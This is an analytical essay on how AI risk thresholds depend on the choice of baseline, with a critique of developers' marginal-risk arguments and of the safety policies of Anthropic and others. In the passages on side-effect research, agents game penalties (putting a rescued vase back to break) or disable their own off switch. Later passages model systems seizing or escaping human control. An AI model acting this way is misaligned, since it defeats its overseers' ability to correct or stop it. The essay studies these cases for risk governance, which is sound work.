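| No AI | Nobody has any AI | 0.20% | +0.80 |
| AI of a fixed past year | AI never advanced beyond 2023 | 0.25% | +0.75 |
| Developer's previous model | That model is the best anyone has | 0.60% | +0.40 |
| Models now available | Nobody releases anything more | 0.85% | +0.15 |
| Models expected soon | The developer holds back, but rivals release their next models | 0.98% | +0.02 |
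| The system doing nothing | DNA companies rely on the model, but it checks no orders | 3.00% | −2.00 |

A regulator who allowed at most 0.1 points of added risk would reject the model under the first four baselines and approve it under the last two. Under the last baseline, the model seems to reduce risk.

Only the fifth baseline isolates the effect of this release, because it describes what would probably happen if the developer held the model back. The first two measure the risk that AI companies have added together, so the developer could fairly object that they attribute the risk from its rivals' models to it as well. But if every company used the fifth baseline, each might truthfully report a tiny addition while none was held responsible for the rise from 0.20 to 1 percent.

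Comparing today's risk with the actual risk in a fixed past year can also attribute dangers to AI that it didn't cause. DNA synthesis might have become cheaper since 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI, and the comparison would count the extra danger as risk added by AI. A better baseline holds AI at its 2023 level and lets everything else change, but then someone has to estimate how dangerous that hypothetical world would be.

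### When added risk is the right measure

Koessler and colleagues think that a limit should usually apply to added risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. Criminals would attack computer networks even without AI, so it would make little sense to hold a developer responsible for all of their attacks. Koessler and colleagues contrast existing dangers with new ones that would not exist without AI, such as AI systems going rogue. The baseline risk of a new danger is zero, so the added risk equals the total.

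*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes estimating the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimating how much the models add. It notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. This is true in comparison with a world without AI, but if the comparison is with models now available, and one of those could also escape human control, the baseline is above zero. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether a limit on loss-of-control risk effectively applies to the total risk or only to the increase over current models.

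Koessler and colleagues also want developers to state the increase in absolute terms, as percentage points or numbers of deaths, rather than as a proportion. They point out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A proportional limit also becomes looser as the baseline risk rises. In the example above, a rule allowing a 10 percent increase would permit an extra 0.02 percentage points over the no-AI baseline but 0.098 over the models expected soon. A developer who chose the higher baseline would measure a smaller increase and be allowed a larger one. For an entirely new danger, the proportion is undefined because the baseline is zero.

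Koessler and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open. They are unsure whether it should include today's AI systems and, if so, whether a company's own systems count or only its competitors'. They are also unsure whether to include systems that competitors are expected to release. In the example, that last decision alone changes the added risk from 0.15 to 0.02 points. Koessler and colleagues insist only that somebody define the baseline clearly, and note that whoever defines it would have to estimate its risk before setting the limit.

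### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the policies were inconsistent about which type they referred to.

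The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, described some of the differences in 2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before accounting for safeguards. Microsoft compared a model with the tools and information currently available, including models that anyone can download. Meta asked whether a model would enable a "net new" outcome, meaning one that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' leading models. Applied to the biology model, Anthropic's method would have given roughly 0.75 points and the other two roughly 0.15.

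The Forum sees drawbacks in both types of baseline. A fixed standard is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful company whose competitors ignore it, and it doesn't account for other changes in the world. A moving baseline adapts to such changes but may allow "risk creep", in which many small additions build up. Chen and Alaga are also concerned about risk creep. They recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from AI before it becomes unacceptable. Saying which baseline they use would take almost no effort. A developer could also report the added risk under both types, so that readers could see how much a reassuring result depended on the choice of baseline.

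Researchers often choose a baseline when they design an experiment. In a human-uplift study, they measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with an AI model than without one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such studies typically compare a model's answers with what people can find by searching the internet. It says that comparing a new model with other models instead has some value, but warns against using this comparison as the basis for releasing open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The internet comparison has also become less clear because search engines now show answers written by AI, so participants who are allowed only a search engine may still be getting help from a model.

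*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a much wider comparison. Its scenarios include phishing, data theft and ransomware attacks on small businesses. The baseline assumes that attackers make no significant use of AI, and the added risk is the increase if every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. The result is useful to a government planning its defences, but no company could use it to decide whether its next model was safe to release, because it measures the effect of AI in general.

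*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers still have no shared baseline and variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models. By contrast, most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against predefined criteria and a stable baseline. European transport regulators use a relative rule, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But a new railway signalling system replaces one with a long accident record and a level of risk that regulators have already accepted, whereas the AI models now on the market have neither.

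Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure AI risk so that companies can be compared and a build-up of risk across the industry can be detected. They classify it as a shortcoming in implementation, a category they use where experts broadly agree on what to do. That classification seems optimistic, because companies that use a 2023 baseline and companies that use today's models as the baseline disagree about what they should be responsible for, and better implementation will not resolve that disagreement.

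### What it means for a system to do nothing

The sixth baseline in the table comes from research on side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to train AI agents that complete a task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × (deviation from the baseline)

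Here β is the weight given to damage. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines with several ways of measuring deviation in small simulated grid worlds.

With a starting-state baseline, the agent compares the world with how it was at the beginning. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry human while the agent tries to reach a goal. Under two of the three main penalties, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt, because the human would otherwise eat it, an irreversible change. The agent would be penalized for that change even though it had not caused it, much as a developer would be under a literal 2023 baseline.

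The inaction baseline compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. This solved the sushi problem but created another. In a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt and break. Under several of the penalties, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so those penalties treated an intact vase as a deviation.

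With a **stepwise inaction** baseline, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything it has done so far. Every penalty that used this baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour. But the baseline needs an extra step to catch delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks later, the baseline already includes the damage by then. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future both after the action and after doing nothing, and compare the results.

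No baseline was best at everything. In a test where the agent could disable its own off switch, every penalty based on the starting state prevented this, but some based on inaction did not. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a more basic problem with stepwise inaction. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Because its actions are compared with that crash, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but it is hard to define an equivalent for every possible task.

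The biology model's baseline risk of 3 percent is similar to that crash. It is so high only because the DNA companies have come to rely on the model for screening. If they had kept their old screening software, that software would be a more sensible baseline, and the model would get credit only for improving on it. The more people depend on an AI system, the more harm stopping it would do, and the more dangerous the system could become while still posing less risk than the inaction baseline.

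### Harms hidden by benefits

Even with an agreed baseline, two systems that add the same risk can differ in how often they harm people who would have been safe without them, and many people would care about that difference. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both have an 80 percent survival rate, but Treatment 1 kills no one. Half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have survived untreated, which is one in ten of all patients treated.

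Richens and colleagues define the harm from an action by comparing it with a default action, such as giving a placebo. The harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, averaged over all possible outcomes, with a zero wherever they would not have been. The benefit is the same calculation in the other direction. They prove that

expected gain over the default = expected benefit − expected harm

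Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both have a net benefit of 0.3, so net benefit alone can't distinguish them. Richens and colleagues propose giving extra weight to the harm. In a statistical model of an antipsychotic drug, they found that a slightly lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90 percent while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2 percent.

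Two AI systems can add the same net risk of catastrophe even if only one of them causes any. Suppose the risk without AI is 5 percent. One system prevents two percentage points of that risk and causes none. Another prevents four points but causes two points of new risk. The total is 3 percent with either system, so the added risk is −2 points. Someone who cares only about humanity's chance of survival would consider them equally good. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause a disaster than to fail to prevent one would prefer the first, but a limit on added risk would not reflect that preference.

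A limit on harm is harder to check, because nobody can observe what happens both with and without the AI system. If we know only that the risk is 5 percent without the system and 3 percent with it, the chance that it causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened could be anything from zero to 3 percent. Narrowing that range requires a causal model of how the system changes events.

### When something else would have caused the catastrophe

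Comparing outcomes with and without a system can also make a dangerous system look harmless. Suppose companies A and B both use a flawed training method, and there is a 10 percent chance that the flaw would lead their systems to seize control. If so, A's system would seize control in March, and B's would do so in April if nothing else had done so first.

With both systems deployed, the risk for the year is 10 percent. If A doesn't deploy its system, the risk is still 10 percent, because B's system does the same thing a month later. A's added risk is therefore zero. B's is also zero, because A's system would act first anyway. Both companies would pass even a rule that allowed no added risk, yet the danger would disappear if neither deployed its system.

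This result depends on the two systems failing together. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of seizing control, the total risk would be 19 percent, and each company would add nine percentage points.

The effect can be large even when no other developer is certain to build the system. In a comment on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, a reader imagines three developers and puts the chance of catastrophe at 89.28 percent with all of them and 86.4 percent without one. These figures follow if each developer independently has an 80 percent chance of building the dangerous system and catastrophe is 90 percent likely if anyone does. Each developer then adds 2.88 percentage points. The three additions total 8.64 points, about a tenth of the risk that the developers create together.

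Philosophers have long known of this problem. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack made no difference to whether he died, yet it clearly harmed him. In a more realistic example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

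Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's action. Koessler and colleagues suggest the same test for deciding which harms an AI risk threshold should cover. The test would exclude the catastrophe that company A's system caused.

Beckers and colleagues use a more refined test, which removes the suspected cause but may hold other facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, B's system did not seize control, because A's system seized it first. If we hold that fixed and remove A's system, there is no catastrophe, so A caused it.

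An outcome counts as harm only if it is also worse than a default level of wellbeing, which people have to choose. This keeps the definition from being too broad. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but Batman has not harmed him unless Robin had good reason to expect the clubs.

The choice of alternatives still matters. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob much more severely. Bob compares it with being warned in time to steer around the obstacle himself. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car harmed Bob on either comparison, but the manufacturer cannot argue that the harm was justified if warning Bob was a real option. An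 AI developer who compares a release with a rival's worse release is in the manufacturer's position. The public may reply, like Bob, that the developer left out an option, such as delaying the release or adding safeguards.

The two research groups disagree about which definition works better. Richens and colleagues have a more complex version of theirs that can handle backup causes, but Beckers and colleagues object to relying on a default action. If a doctor follows the standard guidelines and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction, the doctor has taken the default action and so, by Richens and colleagues' definition, has done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful, and that nobody can compute it except in simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is hard in general but expect real cases to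 involve few variables. That is reasonable for a case with one car and one driver, but a model of how an AI system might affect the whole world would be far larger.

Causation and added risk are useful for different decisions. If a regulator can stop only company A, doing so will not make anyone safer, which is why A's added risk is zero. A regulator who can stop both companies should assess them together, which gives an added risk of the full 10 percent. An added risk of zero does not excuse A, just as the rebels' plans would not excuse whoever sent the drone.

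### Proving a limit on a difference

For an absolute threshold, the verifier in guaranteed-safe AI has to prove only that the risk with the system is at most some number U. For a relative threshold, it also has to prove that the baseline risk is at least some number L. Together these guarantee that

added risk ≤ U − L

Suppose the verifier can show that the biology model's risk is between 0.9 and 1.1 percent, and that the risk with models now available is between 0.7 and 1.0 percent. The midpoints differ by 0.15 percentage points, but the verifier can guarantee only that the added risk is at most 0.4 points (1.1 − 0.7), because the uncertainties in the two estimates add up.

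A developer who wants to pass this test can make the system safer or argue for a higher estimate of the risk without it. Raising L from 0.7 to 1.0 would cut the guaranteed limit from 0.4 to 0.1 points without changing the model. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates of their own risk. A relative threshold also gives them a reason to produce high estimates of the risk from everyone else.

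It also reverses the usual meaning of caution. Safety engineers guard against mistakes by deliberately overestimating dangers, which is right for U but wrong for L. For example, the figure of one in 14,000 per year for natural extinction is an upper bound, so subtracting it from an AI system's risk could understate the risk the system adds.

Zero is the only lower bound L on the baseline risk that needs no evidence, and setting L to zero turns the relative test into an absolute one. So for the same permitted number, a relative threshold is never harder to meet than an absolute one, and any extra risk it permits depends entirely on evidence that the world would be dangerous without the AI system. It seems fair to make the developer supply that evidence and to set L at the lowest credible estimate.

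Comparing two systems directly can avoid some of this uncertainty. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that added risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability well. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody knows the correct outcome for either. A verifier could do something similar by running its world model twice under the same circumstances, once with the system and once without. Catastrophes that happen in both runs cancel out:

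added risk = P(catastrophe only with the system) − P(catastrophe only without it)

The first term on the right corresponds to harm as Richens and colleagues define it. Proving that this term is below 0.1 points also proves that the added risk is below 0.1 points, so the verifier doesn't need a separate lower bound on the baseline. A test that requires this proof would also reject a system that causes two points of catastrophe while preventing four, but company A would still pass because its catastrophe happens in both runs. A pessimistic world model would make this test easier to pass too, because the more runs end in catastrophe without the system, the fewer remain in which the system could cause one.

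Both methods require the world model to predict what other people would do if the developer withheld its model. For the biology model, the baseline of 0.98 percent assumes that rivals will release similar models soon. If there is only an even chance of this, and their models would add almost nothing once the new one was available, the baseline falls to about 0.92 percent and the added risk rises from 0.02 to about 0.08 percentage points. If withholding the model would persuade rivals to wait too, the baseline is 0.85 percent and the added risk is 0.15 points. To prove any of these numbers, the verifier would need a trustworthy model of how company executives, governments and potential terrorists would behave.

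Choosing a baseline is much easier when an AI system replaces something with a long record. A company that wants AI to run an electricity grid can use decades of data on power cuts under human operators as its baseline. The developer of the biology model has no such record. Once it releases the model, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't, so if it exaggerated its forecast of what rivals would have done, nobody may ever find out.

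## Rivals' less safe systems as the baseline

A developer that measures its model against its rivals' models can treat their carelessness as a reason to go ahead. The argument runs:

1. A rival will build a comparable or more dangerous system anyway.
2. One developer's restraint therefore barely changes the total risk.
3. A careful developer at the frontier of AI lowers the total risk, through its research, its example and its advice to governments.
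4. So a careful developer should go ahead, even with a system that would be too dangerous if nobody else were building one.

The first two premises show at most that going ahead does little harm. Anyone who claims that it does good also needs the third.

Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. They say similar reasoning sometimes applies in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do. But those laboratories work under much stricter oversight than AI developers.

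### What companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks describing how they intend to handle severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models as a baseline.

| Company | Version | How other developers' models matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
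| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerously capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
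| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI set out the most detailed conditions. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability, its two levels of dangerous ability, without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area only if it

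- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change,
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and
- shares information to support that claim.

The third condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level, but that level still determines how far OpenAI may lower them. Anthropic's 2025 clause was looser about timing, since it could apply before a rival had passed a threshold.

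It is hard to confirm any of this from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Judging a rival's model is harder, because companies keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do. A company that overrates a rival's capabilities or underrates its safeguards can more easily justify weakening its own safeguards, which commercial pressure already encourages.

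A proper assessment takes a lot of information. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, covers a single section of an Anthropic report, but the reviewers drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Companies have occasionally tested each other's models, but they seldom know this much about a competitor.

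### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Williams and colleagues, the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions because of competitors only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a bad actor whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments.

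In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This commitment was worded as an absolute standard, with the exception in a footnote. Many readers took it as a firm promise to pause if necessary. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the footnote had made all the commitments conditional in principle, and that Anthropic failed to correct the impression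 that the promise was binding.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which what is sensible for each developer depends on what the others do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

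According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards, which the company could weaken if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections already in place. But it had committed to protecting future systems well enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, and that commitment became a recommendation to the whole industry.

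Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current policy on December 2. It contains special rules for decisions that rely on the risk from other developers. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution, it must publish an analysis of

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors',
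- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk,
- what benefits it expects from continuing, and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. This makes the argument harder to use casually, but everyone who votes is still part of Anthropic's governance.

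Anthropic also limits the argument to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This excludes risks that rivals would stop posing under a joint agreement, because those are avoidable. The policy includes no test for telling avoidable risks from unavoidable ones.

Three further commitments depend directly on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could either replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

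If Anthropic is clearly ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay its own work until it can.

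If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay in the situation that prompted the new policy. If Anthropic and two rivals are all close to a highly capable model and one rival has weak safeguards, the first two commitments do not apply, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but a single careless rival is enough to make waiting optional.

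Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, but came to view it more favourably. If Anthropic had retained both its promise to pause and the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. They prefer a company that is open about what it will do to one that retains a promise it would not honour. This is a good argument for honesty about the policy, but whether the policy is acceptable depends on the premises behind it.

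### How Anthropic weighs risk against benefit

Since February 2026 Anthropic has had to publish regular Risk Reports explaining whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of these, covers four dangers:

| Danger | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI sabotaging an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automating research in key fields | Very low |
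| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

For each danger, Anthropic considers both the marginal risk, with other developers' systems as the baseline, and an "absolute" risk, which it defines unusually as the risk from the whole industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The absolute risk therefore covers more than Anthropic's own models, but the industry's actual risk could be much higher if other developers are less careful. The measure is a useful check because a developer can't make it look smaller by pointing to a reckless competitor.

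On the other side, Anthropic lists three benefits of being a frontier company. It can direct its models towards especially valuable uses, such as biological research, make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy and governments to require, and tell the public what advanced models do more credibly than an outsider could. Only the benefit from safety practices depends on other developers following its example.

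Anthropic concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do such things. It reaches this conclusion in one short paragraph, without quantifying the benefits or the risks. That matters less while the risks are low, and the company acknowledges that its argument may have to rely more on the benefits if the risks rise.

By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post also reports that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company also disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that was stronger than anything it had released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model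 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident about this model than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

Anthropic again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with disclosing embarrassing failures it could have hidden, and sees some merit in several of the claimed benefits. But he observes that Anthropic obviously cannot be objective about whether its own existence is good for the world. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

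### Will a rival build it anyway?

A developer's forecast of what its rivals will do depends partly on what they expect it to do. Suppose two companies would each stop if the other did. Each can correctly say that its rival is going ahead, but the rival is doing so only because it believes the same about the first company. They could avoid the danger by both stopping, though neither can avoid it alone.

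Some recent decisions suggest that rivals sometimes hold back models over safety concerns. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A forecast that competitors will release whatever they can would have been wrong in both cases.

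But holding back a release is a much smaller step than halting development. An analyst told Axios that if others slowed down and Anthropic did not also pause internally, it would probably reach human-level general AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get there first.

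The argument that a rival would build the system anyway also leaves out when the rival would build it. If the rival is a year behind, a leader that waits gives everyone up to a year to prepare, even if the rival eventually builds the same system. Anthropic accepts this reasoning in its commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead, which amounts to using its lead for safety.

A developer that sincerely believes the first premise should want rules that would make it false. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation than it was in early 2026. Amodei has since proposed legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of AI development. Such proposals are some evidence of sincerity, but a company could support them in public and still prefer the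 race to continue.

### When one developer's restraint matters

Suppose the first premise is true and a rival has already released a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues show that whether a second developer with an equally capable model can now relax its safeguards without making the world less safe depends on the kind of harm.

The case for relaxing is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who can get help from one model may not need another. But this holds only under three conditions. Would-be attackers must know that the rival's model can help them. Switching to it must be easy, which it may not be if they have to run a downloaded model on their own computers. And using both models must give them no more help than using the rival's alone, which may not be the case if the models have different strengths. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable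 and the third unlikely to hold.

Suppose ten groups want to build a biological weapon, but only four know about the careless rival's model and can use it. If a better-known developer then drops its safeguards, the number of groups with AI help could rise from four to ten. Most of the danger would then come from the second developer's decision, even though the rival's model was already available.

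The harm from accidents usually grows with the number of people exposed. If a flawed model gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, a second model with the same flaw and as many new users doubles the expected number of victims, because the first developer's carelessness does not protect the second developer's customers.

The argument is weakest for loss of control, at least while the risk from each system is small. Two systems that each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control have a combined chance of

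1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent

so a developer that holds one back cuts the total almost in half. Escaped systems might also exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse, and the combined danger would then be greater than this.

### Three developers with a 72 percent risk each

The sum looks very different when each system is extremely dangerous. Take the earlier example of three developers, where each independently has an 80 percent chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and catastrophe is 90 percent likely if anyone does. Whoever gets there first decides humanity's fate, because a safe first system prevents more dangerous ones from appearing later. With n developers, the total risk is

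0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

because 0.2ⁿ is the chance that none of them succeeds in building such a system.

| Developers | Total risk | Added by the last developer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 |
| 4 | 89.86% | 0.58 |
| 10 | Just under 90% | 0.00004 |

The tenth developer adds only about one chance in 2.7 million, because catastrophe is already almost certain without it. It would therefore meet a limit of one in a million on added risk, even though its system is just as dangerous as the first developer's.

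The same thing happens if a safe first system gives no protection against later ones. Each developer then has an independent 72 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 72 percent with one developer, 92.2 percent with two and 97.8 percent with three, so the third adds 5.6 points.

A useful check is to divide the risk that a developer adds by the risk it would pose if it were the only one. A low ratio means that somebody else is very likely to cause the same harm. The ratio is 99 percent for the two systems with a 1 percent risk. For the third developer in the table, it is 2.88/72, or 4 percent, which is the chance that neither of the other two builds such a system.

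A safe system and a deadly one released when catastrophe is already almost certain might each add 0.01 points of risk, so a regulator who sees only the added risk cannot tell them apart. The regulator could distinguish them if developers also had to report the risk their system would pose alone. Anthropic has made a similar commitment to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its marginal contribution is limited. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* uses the phrase "you should see the other guy" for the excuse this commitment guards against.

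Cooperation should also be easier when the risk is larger. A company that faces a small risk and a large profit may want to go ahead whatever its rivals do. But few executives would knowingly accept a 72 percent chance of killing everyone, including themselves, if they were sure that no rival would go ahead. If the developers in this example understood their situation, each would prefer a joint halt, and their main problem would be trusting one another. In practice they may disagree about the risk, and someone who puts it at 1 percent has much less reason to stop.

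### Can a careful developer lower the total?

The third premise can be true even in this bleak example. Suppose two of the developers are careless, with the usual 90 percent chance of catastrophe if they are first, and the third is careful, with a 50 percent chance. All three are equally likely to get there first, so the total risk is

0.992 × (⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 90%) = 76.1 percent

Without the careful developer, the total probability of catastrophe would be 86.4 percent. Taking part reduces it by about ten percentage points, because the careful developer might finish before a less careful rival. Its participation lowers the total as long as its own chance of failure is below about 81 percent.

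A developer could use this argument to justify a system with an 80 percent chance of killing everyone, because it would still count as an improvement over rivals' less safe systems. Under Anthropic's definition of absolute risk, which assumes that every developer behaves like the careful one, the figure would be 49.6 percent, which no regulator would accept either.

The calculation also assumes that the careful developer has no effect on the other two. Amodei believes that it can make them safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic over other companies because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says the companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Williams and Freund, writing from outside Anthropic, report that eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks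 after Anthropic published the first, and that these frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

But a leading company also speeds up its rivals. Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension" between this effect and the influence a company gains by being at the front. Discussing the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz says that other developers copy Anthropic's models by training on their answers, use Claude in their own research and pick up ideas from the company. He adds that Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the field, and that competitors push harder when they fall behind.

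A modest amount of acceleration can cancel the benefit. Suppose that without the careful developer, each careless one would have only a 50 percent chance of building the dangerous system, instead of 80 percent. The total risk without the careful developer would then be

0.9 × (1 − 0.5²) = 67.5 percent

which is lower than the 76.1 percent with it. The break-even point is about 61 percent. If the careless developers' chances of success would have been below that without the careful one, its presence makes the world more dangerous, however good its intentions.

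Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. Amodei argues that the company's record supports its strategy and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These sacrifices are evidence of good faith, but they do not show whether Anthropic has done more to slow its rivals or make them safer than to speed them up.

The second and third premises are also in tension. If a developer is influential enough to make the whole industry safer by adding a safeguard, its example should also matter when it removes one. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

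### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If every bandit steals one bowl, each has clearly harmed one villager. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, the villagers still lose all their food, but each bandit might claim to have harmed no one because nobody could notice the loss of a single bean.

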